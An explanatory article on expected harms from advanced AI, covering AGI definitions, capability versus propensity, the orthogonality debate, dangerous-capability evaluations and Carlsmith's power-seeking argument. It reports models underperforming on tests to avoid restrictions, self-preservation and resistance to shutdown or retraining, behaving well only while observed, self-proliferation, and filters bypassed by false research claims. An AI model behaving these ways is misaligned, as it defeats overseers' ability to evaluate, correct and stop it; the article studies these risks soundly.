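# What harms advanced AI is expected to cause, and why the concern is about capability

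## What capability means, and which harms are expected from advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which usually require human intelligence, such as writing text or recognising a face. "Advanced AI" loosely means the most capable current systems and the more capable ones that researchers expect to follow. Many researchers think such systems could contribute to catastrophes, such as crippling attacks on computer networks, engineered epidemics, AI systems that people can no longer correct or switch off, or a slow loss of human influence over how the world goes. Others think the fear is overblown or misdirected. Much of the debate is about what AI systems can do and what follows from that, and rather little is about whether a machine could be conscious or hostile.

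On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the much-cited computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics answered that scientists should attend to the known harms of AI before speculative ones, and that AI companies profit when the public overrates their products. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. The statement won wide agreement partly because it is so short. It gives no mechanism or probability and does not specify what kind of AI its signatories had in mind.

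### General-purpose AI, AGI and superintelligence

General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks across different fields. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes computer code and answers questions about chemistry is general-purpose, whereas a program that only plays chess is "narrow" AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to define its subject. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which surveys the evidence and had an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It counts even a model that predicts the structure of molecules as general-purpose, because biologists can adapt it to many different problems. The term describes systems that already exist, regardless of how well they do their tasks.

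Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming, as opposed to physical work. Other writers use different standards. LawAI's literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* covers 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. Some of these terms describe the form a system might take or the scientific route to it, while others describe its effects on society or particular critical capabilities.

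Most of the well-known definitions of AGI are about performance. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine of them. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify how the system works inside or whether it has experiences. There are exceptions. Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, required that systems rival the human brain in complexity and speed, although he also required that they be usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands.

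Morris and colleagues like OpenAI's focus on performance but object to measuring it by economic value, for two reasons. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market value. And law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do, in which case it would produce no economic value. They therefore count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

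Their own scheme has two axes. Depth is how well a system performs a task compared with people, and breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given depth. Above the level of "no AI" the scheme has five grades:

| Grade | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
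| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Competent AGI |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Spelling and grammar checkers | Expert AGI |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Artificial superintelligence |

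From "Competent" upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system receives a grade when it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on a few. OpenAI's definition of AGI fits the "Exceptional" grade best, while several older definitions fit "Competent". Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may disagree only about whether the threshold is the 50th percentile or the 99th.

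Superintelligence is the most capable category in the scheme, in which a system outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks. Many writers are stricter and reserve the word for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

The two axes also show why AI could be dangerous before it reaches AGI, since great depth in a single hazardous field may be enough. Morris and colleagues say that the order in which a system acquires its skills could matter for safety, and give the example of a system that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning.

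### Capability, propensity and access

A capability is something an AI system can reliably do when directed to, whether or not it normally would. Propensity is what the system tends to do in ordinary use. Access means the tools, permissions, money and connections it can use to affect the world.

A locksmith may be capable of opening any door in town but unwilling to open one without the owner's consent. Paintings in a house whose address she doesn't have are safe from her. If a thief drives her there and persuades her that he lives in the house and has lost his key, she will open the door, even though her skill and character haven't changed. Something similar happens with AI systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers got past filters on chemical-weapons questions by claiming to need the information for legitimate research.

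Most tests of AI systems measure only skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as concerned with what systems can and cannot do, and sets aside studies of what happens once people use the systems in real settings. A high score is therefore evidence of what a system can do, but little evidence of whether people will use it to cause harm. A low score can also mislead. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions, so the tests understated what the models could do.

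An AI system can develop the wrong propensity without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision) to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal. This is a harmless example of misalignment, the pursuit of aims that a system's developers and users did not intend.

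Access depends mostly on the people who install a system. An AI agent with permission to rent cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as starting copies of itself elsewhere, even if both run on the same model. What the system is connected to also matters, since a mistake in an energy grid does more harm than one in a booking form.

### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, based on how the harm comes about. They warn that these groups overlap and leave out some risks.

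Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Common forms are fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, which mostly target women and girls. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, which helps explain how impostors persuade employees and relatives to send money. Criminals and governments can also use AI to manipulate opinion. In laboratory studies, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, though there is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The most serious misuse concerns are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. They can also explain laboratory procedures, and in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices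 make biological or chemical weapons.

Malfunctions are failures of the system itself. Many are ordinary reliability faults, such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice. These faults can do more harm in an agent, because people have fewer chances to step in before it acts. The most extreme malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with extreme difficulty or not at all. A system would need several abilities together to cause this, including carrying out long plans, evading oversight and continuing to run when people try to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked these abilities at the necessary level but were improving in relevant areas. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take it seriously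 and count human extinction among the possible results.

Systemic risks arise from the widespread use of AI, even when no one misuses it and it works as intended. (The European Union's AI Act gives the phrase a different, legal meaning.) One such risk is disruption of work. By one estimate, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones involve tasks that AI could perform or assist with, but economists disagree about how many jobs would disappear. The other risk is that people become less able to think and decide for themselves. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI assistance. If such dependence went much further, it could become what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control because they rely on AI for so many important decisions.

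This scheme has no separate heading for two prominent fears: AI systems that speed up AI research, and the seizure of power by a small group. It includes the first as something that could hasten a loss of control. It mentions the second in connection with tampering, in which someone secretly trains hidden objectives into a model that many others then rely on. Both fears cut across the three routes, which suggests treating the scheme as a way to sort mechanisms rather than a full list of dangers.

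The evidence is also stronger for some harms than for others. Fraud and fake images have real victims, and investigators have found that attackers used AI in some cyberattacks. Researchers depend on laboratory experiments, modelling and theoretical argument to assess the most extreme outcomes.

### Grades of catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers very different outcomes. An attack that cut off electricity across a continent for weeks might kill many thousands of people, but the survivors could still rebuild. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish such disasters, however severe, from three irreversible endpoints. Their definitions are useful, though the paper is a conceptual analysis and estimates no probabilities.

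Extinction means no humans are left alive. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive, but they permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. A rebuilt civilisation need not have today's institutions or technology, so the end of modern industry alone would not count as irreversible collapse. Permanent disempowerment means humanity has lost real influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people might still be healthy and prosperous.

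These endpoints differ from a recoverable disaster because they are permanent. That makes the stronger claims hard to prove, because even survivors of a collapse could not observe that recovery will never come. Extinction is also hard to establish because people live in widely scattered places and under very different conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for separate arguments that the harm spreads, that efforts to stop it fail, that the damage reaches the scale of civilisation, and that survival or recovery then fails as well. Disempowerment can happen more quietly, as people gradually hand over decisions, but someone still has to show why they could not take those decisions back. Evidence that AI could cause great damage supports the early steps of such an argument but does not settle the later ones. The Statement on AI Risk names only extinction, the endpoint that requires the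 longest argument.

### Four questions for any case

Any claim that an AI system has caused harm, or will, can be broken into four questions:

1. Did anyone show the capability, and under what conditions?
2. Would anyone, or anything, use it harmfully?
3. Did the system or its user have the access needed to do damage?
4. Did the defences fail?

The second question covers human intent as well as a system's own propensity, because a perfectly obedient system is also dangerous in the hands of a poisoner. Defences include the filters and monitoring that developers build around a model, and protections outside the model, such as software updates, offline backups, and companies that check orders for synthetic DNA against lists of dangerous sequences. Answering "yes" to all four questions establishes that harm occurred or could occur, but how bad it would be and whether people could recover from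 it need a separate argument. The second question means something different for systemic risks, since the harm may come from millions of people using AI for ordinary purposes without intending harm.

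## Why the concern is put in terms of capability

None of those four questions is about whether an AI system is intelligent. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna proposed avoiding the word "intelligence" in discussions of catastrophic risk because she thought it derailed them. She suggested "capabilities" or "competence" instead, so that a "superintelligence" would be called a system with superhuman capabilities. She did not object to the word in other settings, since people trying to build machines that really understand the world have good reason to ask what such understanding consists of.

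People define intelligence differently, so they can agree on everything a system does and still argue about whether it is intelligent. Some dismiss the risk because nobody has defined the word well. Many associate it with being alive, being conscious or having feelings, none of which a system needs to do damage. When a program does something impressive, sceptics often answer that it shows no "real understanding", and some call language models "stochastic parrots" that string together likely words without grasping them. Even if the sceptics are right about how the program works inside, attack code runs just as well whether or not its author understood it. Krakovna also thought that "intelligence" makes people think of mathematics sooner than politics, although skill at manipulating people may matter more to whether a system could outmanoeuvre them.

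She argues that the risk should be taken seriously because the world is on track to develop generally capable AI within a few decades, and such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower people. The two common definitions of general AI she cites both describe what a system can do. One is AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The other comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". She points to two signs that such systems are coming. OpenAI's models gained broader skills from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and scaling laws describe how performance improves regularly as developers add computing power, data and model size. She bases the claim about danger on history, in which humans have driven other species to extinction because language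 and technology let them reshape the environment, even though some animals beat humans at particular mental feats.

The evidence that AI is becoming more capable is much better than the evidence that this is dangerous. People can check whether newer models do more things than older ones without deciding whether the models think. The comparison with humans and other species is looser, since no animal designed humans, tested them or could switch them off. Some critics also hold that what matters is power, which capability does not automatically bring. Putting the concern in terms of capability makes this gap easier to see, but people who raise the concern still need to argue that capability would lead to power.

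### Consciousness and malice

Krakovna was reviving an older answer to an objection that the philosopher John Searle raised in 2014. That October, Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books*. Bostrom, also a philosopher, had warned in the book, published that year, that superintelligent machines might destroy us. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes Searle's central claim that such machines have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle reasoned that a machine could not set out to kill us from malice, because real malice requires consciousness. He did accept that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, so his argument does not rule out harm from misuse.

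The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related objection in a blog post. He thought people who worried about AI had confused real but narrow advances with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and robots using it would be useful tools.

Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, replied to Brooks and others in November 2014. In *Of myths and moonshine*, he wrote that the main worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" (Russell, 2014). The fuller passage in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* explains that he measured the quality of a decision by its expected utility. A utility function, presumably written by a human designer, assigns a value to each possible outcome. Expected utility is the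 sum of those values, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome.

Russell saw two problems with a system that is very good at choosing actions that score well under a given rule. First, the rule may leave out things people care about, because human values are very hard to pin down. Second, a capable enough system will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

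He stated the problem of the incomplete rule mathematically. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values. A delivery company might set a scheduling program to minimise delivery times, with nothing in the objective about the drivers. If less rest means faster deliveries, the best schedule by that objective gives the drivers no rest. This doesn't require any hostility towards the drivers, and a better optimiser would find the schedule sooner.

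In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, published a longer reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which contrasts two stories. In the Hollywood version, machines become so human that they feel pride or resentment and rebel. In Bostrom's version, programs get steadily better at planning and science, and they treat people as resources or competitors because plans that do so work. Bostrom's book explicitly takes no position on whether such a machine would be conscious.

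Searle argued that the chess computer Deep Blue never really played chess against Garry Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious. MIRI replied with a thought experiment in which you are trapped on a giant chessboard and Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush you. You would care which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at that, and very little about whether it counts as a chess player. A real example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in about forty-five minutes in 2012 because its algorithms had defective code. The algorithms had no malice, but they had permission to trade and did the wrong thing quickly. The loss was large but bounded, so the case supports the claim that software can do harm without malice, but it is little evidence about whether a machine could overpower humanity.

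MIRI conceded that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as we do. If so, Searle would have found a limit on what unconscious machines can do, which is a testable claim about capability. Brooks's forecast is harder to test, because it is unclear what experiment would show that a program has the intentionality of a lizard. His better argument was that progress can be slow. Aircraft had flown for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do, and that took new mathematics as well as faster computers. MIRI accepted this but thought it a poor reason to be confident that general AI was centuries away.

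### Ability and aims

Russell's worry only makes sense if a system can be very good at pursuing an aim that people would find terrible. Bostrom calls this idea the orthogonality thesis. He argues that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, weak and strong chess programs share the goal of winning but differ enormously in ability. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else.

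The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have bad goals, but leaves open how likely that is. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the underlying idea and found it reassuring. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he wrote, and he asked why a clever robot would want to depose its masters. MIRI replied that even harmless-sounding goals can give a system reason to acquire resources and remove threats, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

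The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a deeper objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises. The first, the "singularity claim", is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that such an AI could have any goals. Together, the premises seem to imply an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity goes extinct.

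Müller and Cannon think both premises, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, are true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

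Müller and Cannon then test both premises, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, under each meaning of "intelligence". If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is doubtful, because people reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them on ethical grounds and act on the revision. Something far more intelligent should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is doubtful, because a superb chess program can only deal with chess and is no danger to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But a system that can do this should also be able to consider that some things matter more than winning. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why its reasoning would extend that far but not to ethics.

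The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could think about ethics, but to change its final goal it would need a standard for preferring another one, and the standard it has is its present goal. An AI whose only aim is to make paperclips would therefore decide whether to preserve ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and would nearly always keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and offers a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

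He also distinguishes considering a proposition from believing it, which Müller and Cannon conflate when they ask which thoughts are "accessible" to a machine. A machine may be able to consider a proposition without believing it, as most of us can with the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese. A machine whose only goal is to win at Go can understand the sentence "killing everyone has negative utility". It will judge the sentence false if "utility" means games won. If "utility" means human happiness, the machine may agree with the sentence and still act no differently.

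Häggström admits that his reasoning fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out. He also notes that he partly assumed his conclusion when he gave his paperclip maker a stable goal. Even a machine that obeyed an objective morality might not be safe, since that morality could favour replacing humans with something that feels more pleasure.

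Speaking of capability removes the ambiguity, as long as both premises refer to the same abilities. Krakovna cites Legg and Hutter's definition, which Müller and Cannon quote as an example of instrumental intelligence. But the substantive disagreement remains. Ethical reasoning is a capability, and acting on its conclusions is a propensity. Müller and Cannon expect the propensity to come with the capability because it sometimes does in people, while Häggström expects machines to have the capability without the propensity. Human experience supports both views, because people do change their lives after reflection, and many swindlers know that swindling is wrong. But it is weak evidence about machines, whose aims come from training. The disagreement matters little for misuse, where a person supplies the aim, and Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great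 damage if people design or use it badly.

### A model that knows but will not tell

The term "capability" is also difficult to apply. For example, if a chemistry model has learned how to make a poison but always refuses to explain it, it is unclear whether the model has the capability.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use quotation marks because they don't assume that models have a will. In their sense, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. The model has the capability if, under at least some conditions, such as a particular wording of the questions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

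One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the question and see how its answer changes. Suppose a model is asked "What is 23 plus 34?" and answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, and stay the same when "plus" is replaced with "+". A model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will also get the original question right, but it will still answer 57 when the numbers change, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. The same method can expose a model that has memorised the answers to a published test, because it will do worse on new questions of the same kind.

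Suppose researchers ask the chemistry model 200 questions, and it refuses 190 and answers nine of the other ten correctly. A naive score would be 4.5%. But the refusals stay much the same whichever compound the question is about, so the model wasn't trying to answer, and Harding and Sharadin would discard them. That leaves nine successes in ten attempts. They would still want more attempts before drawing a firm conclusion, so the researchers should reword their requests until the model tries more often. If it then succeeds reliably, it already had the capability when it was refusing.

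On this account, training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries to carry them out, and leaves its ability to do so intact. Harding and Sharadin point out that the right prompts get around such training and that a little further training easily undoes it. They also hold that if a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the filtered system could not do harm in that way, but the model itself would keep its ability.

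Harding and Sharadin's account of capability has trouble with a model that never tries a task, whatever the prompt or conditions. Most people would say that training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They are unsure whether that claim is even definitely true or false. They suggest fixing the account by requiring that the model be reasonably likely to do something that would lead to success. For safety purposes the problem is mostly theoretical, since nobody can test every possible prompt, and a model that has refused so far may still comply with a cleverer one.

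Deliberate failure is the more practical problem. In experiments, some models have scored low when high scores would bring restrictions. Such a model might give a different wrong answer to each question and repeat that answer when someone rephrased the question. It would then pass the behavioural test for trying and appear unable to answer correctly. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot show what an output is aimed at, and that researchers may have to examine a model's internal workings.

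### Assuming misuse or misalignment

If refusals are so easy to get around, a cautious assessor shouldn't rely on them much. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Extreme harm could be, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of social and political order. The paper's 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and institutes.

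The rule is a starting point. A developer could still release such a model, but would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. Shevlane and colleagues expect that assurance to be the hardest part. For example, a model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

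They list nine dangerous capabilities and call the list incomplete:

| Capability | What a system that has it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them and evade detection |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict their effect on a person and keep track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise would not |
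| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help people build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many steps and adapt them when something unexpected happens |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make the people who build them much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use, and know facts about itself |
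| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, earn money and rent computers to run other AI systems |

Most of these capabilities are useful for attack or influence. Situational awareness is listed because it would help a misaligned system behave well while observed and differently afterwards. The riskiest scenarios combine several capabilities, but a model doesn't need to have them all, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system may supply what is missing.

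Some of this testing had begun before the list appeared. An evaluation group then called ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with a game in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Official assessments have since included similar categories, and the abilities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* connects with loss of control overlap heavily with those on the list. The developers who added safeguards against weapons misuse in 2025 did much as the rule recommends, acting on what a model might enable before anyone had shown that people would use it that way. Company policies and laws now also use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra duties.

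The rule would be far too pessimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that someone would use a capability harmfully and leaves out whether defences would hold or whether the system would have the access it needed. It makes more sense as a screening rule, since a missed danger does far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. It can also miss dangers, because testers may overlook a capability. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that its results improved greatly when they prompted it to reason in steps. Shevlane and colleagues also deliberately leave out harm from systems that do important jobs badly and harm that depends mainly on wider social and economic forces, so a low score on all nine capabilities doesn't rule out either.

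### Why build a deceptive system at all?

Using the word "capability" rather than "intelligence" raises the question of why developers would give an AI dangerous abilities. One reader asked Krakovna why anyone would create an AI that is highly capable at deception, when it seems safer not to. The question makes sense if abilities are separate, like tools in a box, because developers can then leave out the dangerous ones.

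Krakovna answered that deceptive ability can arise as a side effect of making language models useful to people and good at modelling the world. As the table shows, this is plausible because deceiving someone requires predicting what they will believe after hearing a given sentence, and a good tutor needs the same skill to clear up a misunderstanding. Trying to train a model never to lie would mainly change its propensity to deceive rather than its ability. Another reader answered that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is highly capable at everything, which includes deception.

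These answers rely on the claim that abilities tend to grow together. Krakovna conceded that developers could in principle achieve planning, persuasion and scientific skill separately, though she expected all of them to increase with scale. One critic thought the word "capabilities" hides the claim that they increase together. A robot arm's strength is also a capability, but nobody expects a stronger arm to make a robot better at planning. Terms such as "intelligence" or "cognitive ability" at least suggest that planning, deceiving and doing science so often occur together because they draw on the same skills of reasoning about the world. The critic recommended using several terms, so that people notice when an argument persuades them only if it is phrased with one of them.

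This is the best argument for keeping the older word, but the evidence that abilities come as a single package is mixed. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. Programs that defeated the best Go players had blind spots that much weaker players could exploit. General-purpose models do improve across many tasks as they grow, which fits the idea of a common cause. But Shevlane and colleagues note that some abilities appear only at larger scale, and that performance on others gets worse before it gets better. A model's progress in mathematics is therefore a reason to check whether it has also become better at deceiving people or breaking into networks, but only a direct test can show this.

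## Carlsmith's argument that highly capable systems could take power

A system could have all nine of the dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues list and still never harm anyone. People who fear an AI takeover therefore have to explain why such a system would turn its abilities against humans, and why humans would fail to stop it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to write down every step of that explanation and put a probability on each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then.

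### Why almost any aim favours staying in operation

Pinker asked why a clever robot would want to depose its masters. *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had already offered an answer, arguing that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous without careful design. A robot that plans how to win as many games as possible can work out that it will win none after someone switches it off, and that it would play better with more computers. So it has a reason to avoid being switched off and to get hold of other people's computers, though nobody gave it either goal. Russell's later line about a household robot, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", makes the same point about being switched off.

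Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*, under the name instrumental convergence. He argued that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones. Carlsmith lists these as self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognitive abilities, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's present goals is the least obvious of these. A system whose goal is to prove theorems expects to prove fewer of them if someone retrains it to pursue a different goal, so the retraining is a loss by the standard of its present goal.

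Counting options can help show why power is useful for so many goals. Suppose a system's situation could end in ten different ways, and nobody knows which one the system prefers. Letting people switch it off leads to one of these endings, while staying in operation keeps the other nine within reach. If each ending is equally likely to be the one it prefers, staying in operation is the better choice in nine cases out of ten. This argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood, which critics have attacked.

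A simple version of this behaviour appeared when OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. The hiders scored when nobody saw them, the seekers scored when they saw a hider, and neither team scored for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to wall themselves in with the blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it in their room. Carlsmith points out that the researchers weren't trying to discourage any of this. The experiment is evidence that systems learn to seize resources when that helps them score and nobody penalises it, but a system would have to do much more to take power in the real world.

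Most misbehaviour by AI would not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid for two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one town in certain storms. This could be very harmful, but engineers can find the fault and fix it. The system would be far more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when the engineers tried to remove it. He makes a similar comparison with contamination from nuclear accidents, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

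Gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide, because humans are more capable, and Russell asks whether people would end up in the same position after building machines more capable than themselves. Carlsmith, who uses chimpanzees instead, finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human dominance must owe a lot to culture and technology. People also design AI, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. The comparison is a good reason for caution, but concluding that a takeover is likely requires a more detailed argument.

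### Three properties of a dangerous system

Carlsmith limits his argument to systems with three properties. The first, advanced capability, means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system doesn't have to be AGI or superintelligence, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.

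The second property is agentic planning, which means the system uses a model of how the world works to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does this. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own.

The third is strategic awareness. A system has it if it understands the world well enough to predict, about as accurately as a person could, what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and if it uses that understanding when it plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, adds situational awareness, which is also on Shevlane and colleagues' list.

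Carlsmith admitted that his standard for advanced capability is loose and includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He knew of no capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one existed. If he is right, any policy based on a capability threshold will either cover some harmless systems or miss some dangerous ones.

### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

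| Premise | Probability | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | Capability |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economics |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Propensity, and how well developers can shape and check it |
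| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Propensity and access |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Capability compared with human defences |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement of value |

Only the first premise is about capability alone. The fifth is partly about capability, since a more capable system is harder to stop, but it also depends on how well people respond. A critic could accept every forecast about what AI will be able to do and still reject the conclusion.

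Carlsmith bases his 65% estimate for feasibility on forecasts of AI progress that he does not defend in detail. He gives strong incentives 80% because planning and awareness of the wider world would help with many jobs that people want done. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools are good enough, so developers would have little reason to build strategic planners.

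Carlsmith is most torn about his 40% estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems. Developers using present methods search for a system that behaves well on some measurable test, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives it ends up with. He therefore thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and developers can limit what it can do, monitor it, and train it firmly against any power-seeking they observe. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems, unless the system hides them. A system could hide them only if it cared enough about being deployed to behave well until then and nobody noticed the pretence, which is a fairly specific pattern.

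If systems with this flaw are still tempting to deploy, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that someone will deploy them and that they will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies and governments differ widely in how careful they are, and cautious ones might feel pressure to keep up with the rest. However, he expects smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings.

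Multiplying the six figures gives the overall probability:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

After the first two premises, the cumulative probability is still 52%. It falls to about 21% with the premise that safe systems are much harder to build, and ends near 5% mainly because Carlsmith thinks people would more likely than not contain the damage. If someone were certain that such systems are possible and that developers have strong incentives to build them, Carlsmith's other four figures would still give only about 10%. On his numbers, progress in capability can at most double the risk unless it also changes one's view of how systems will behave or how well people can respond.

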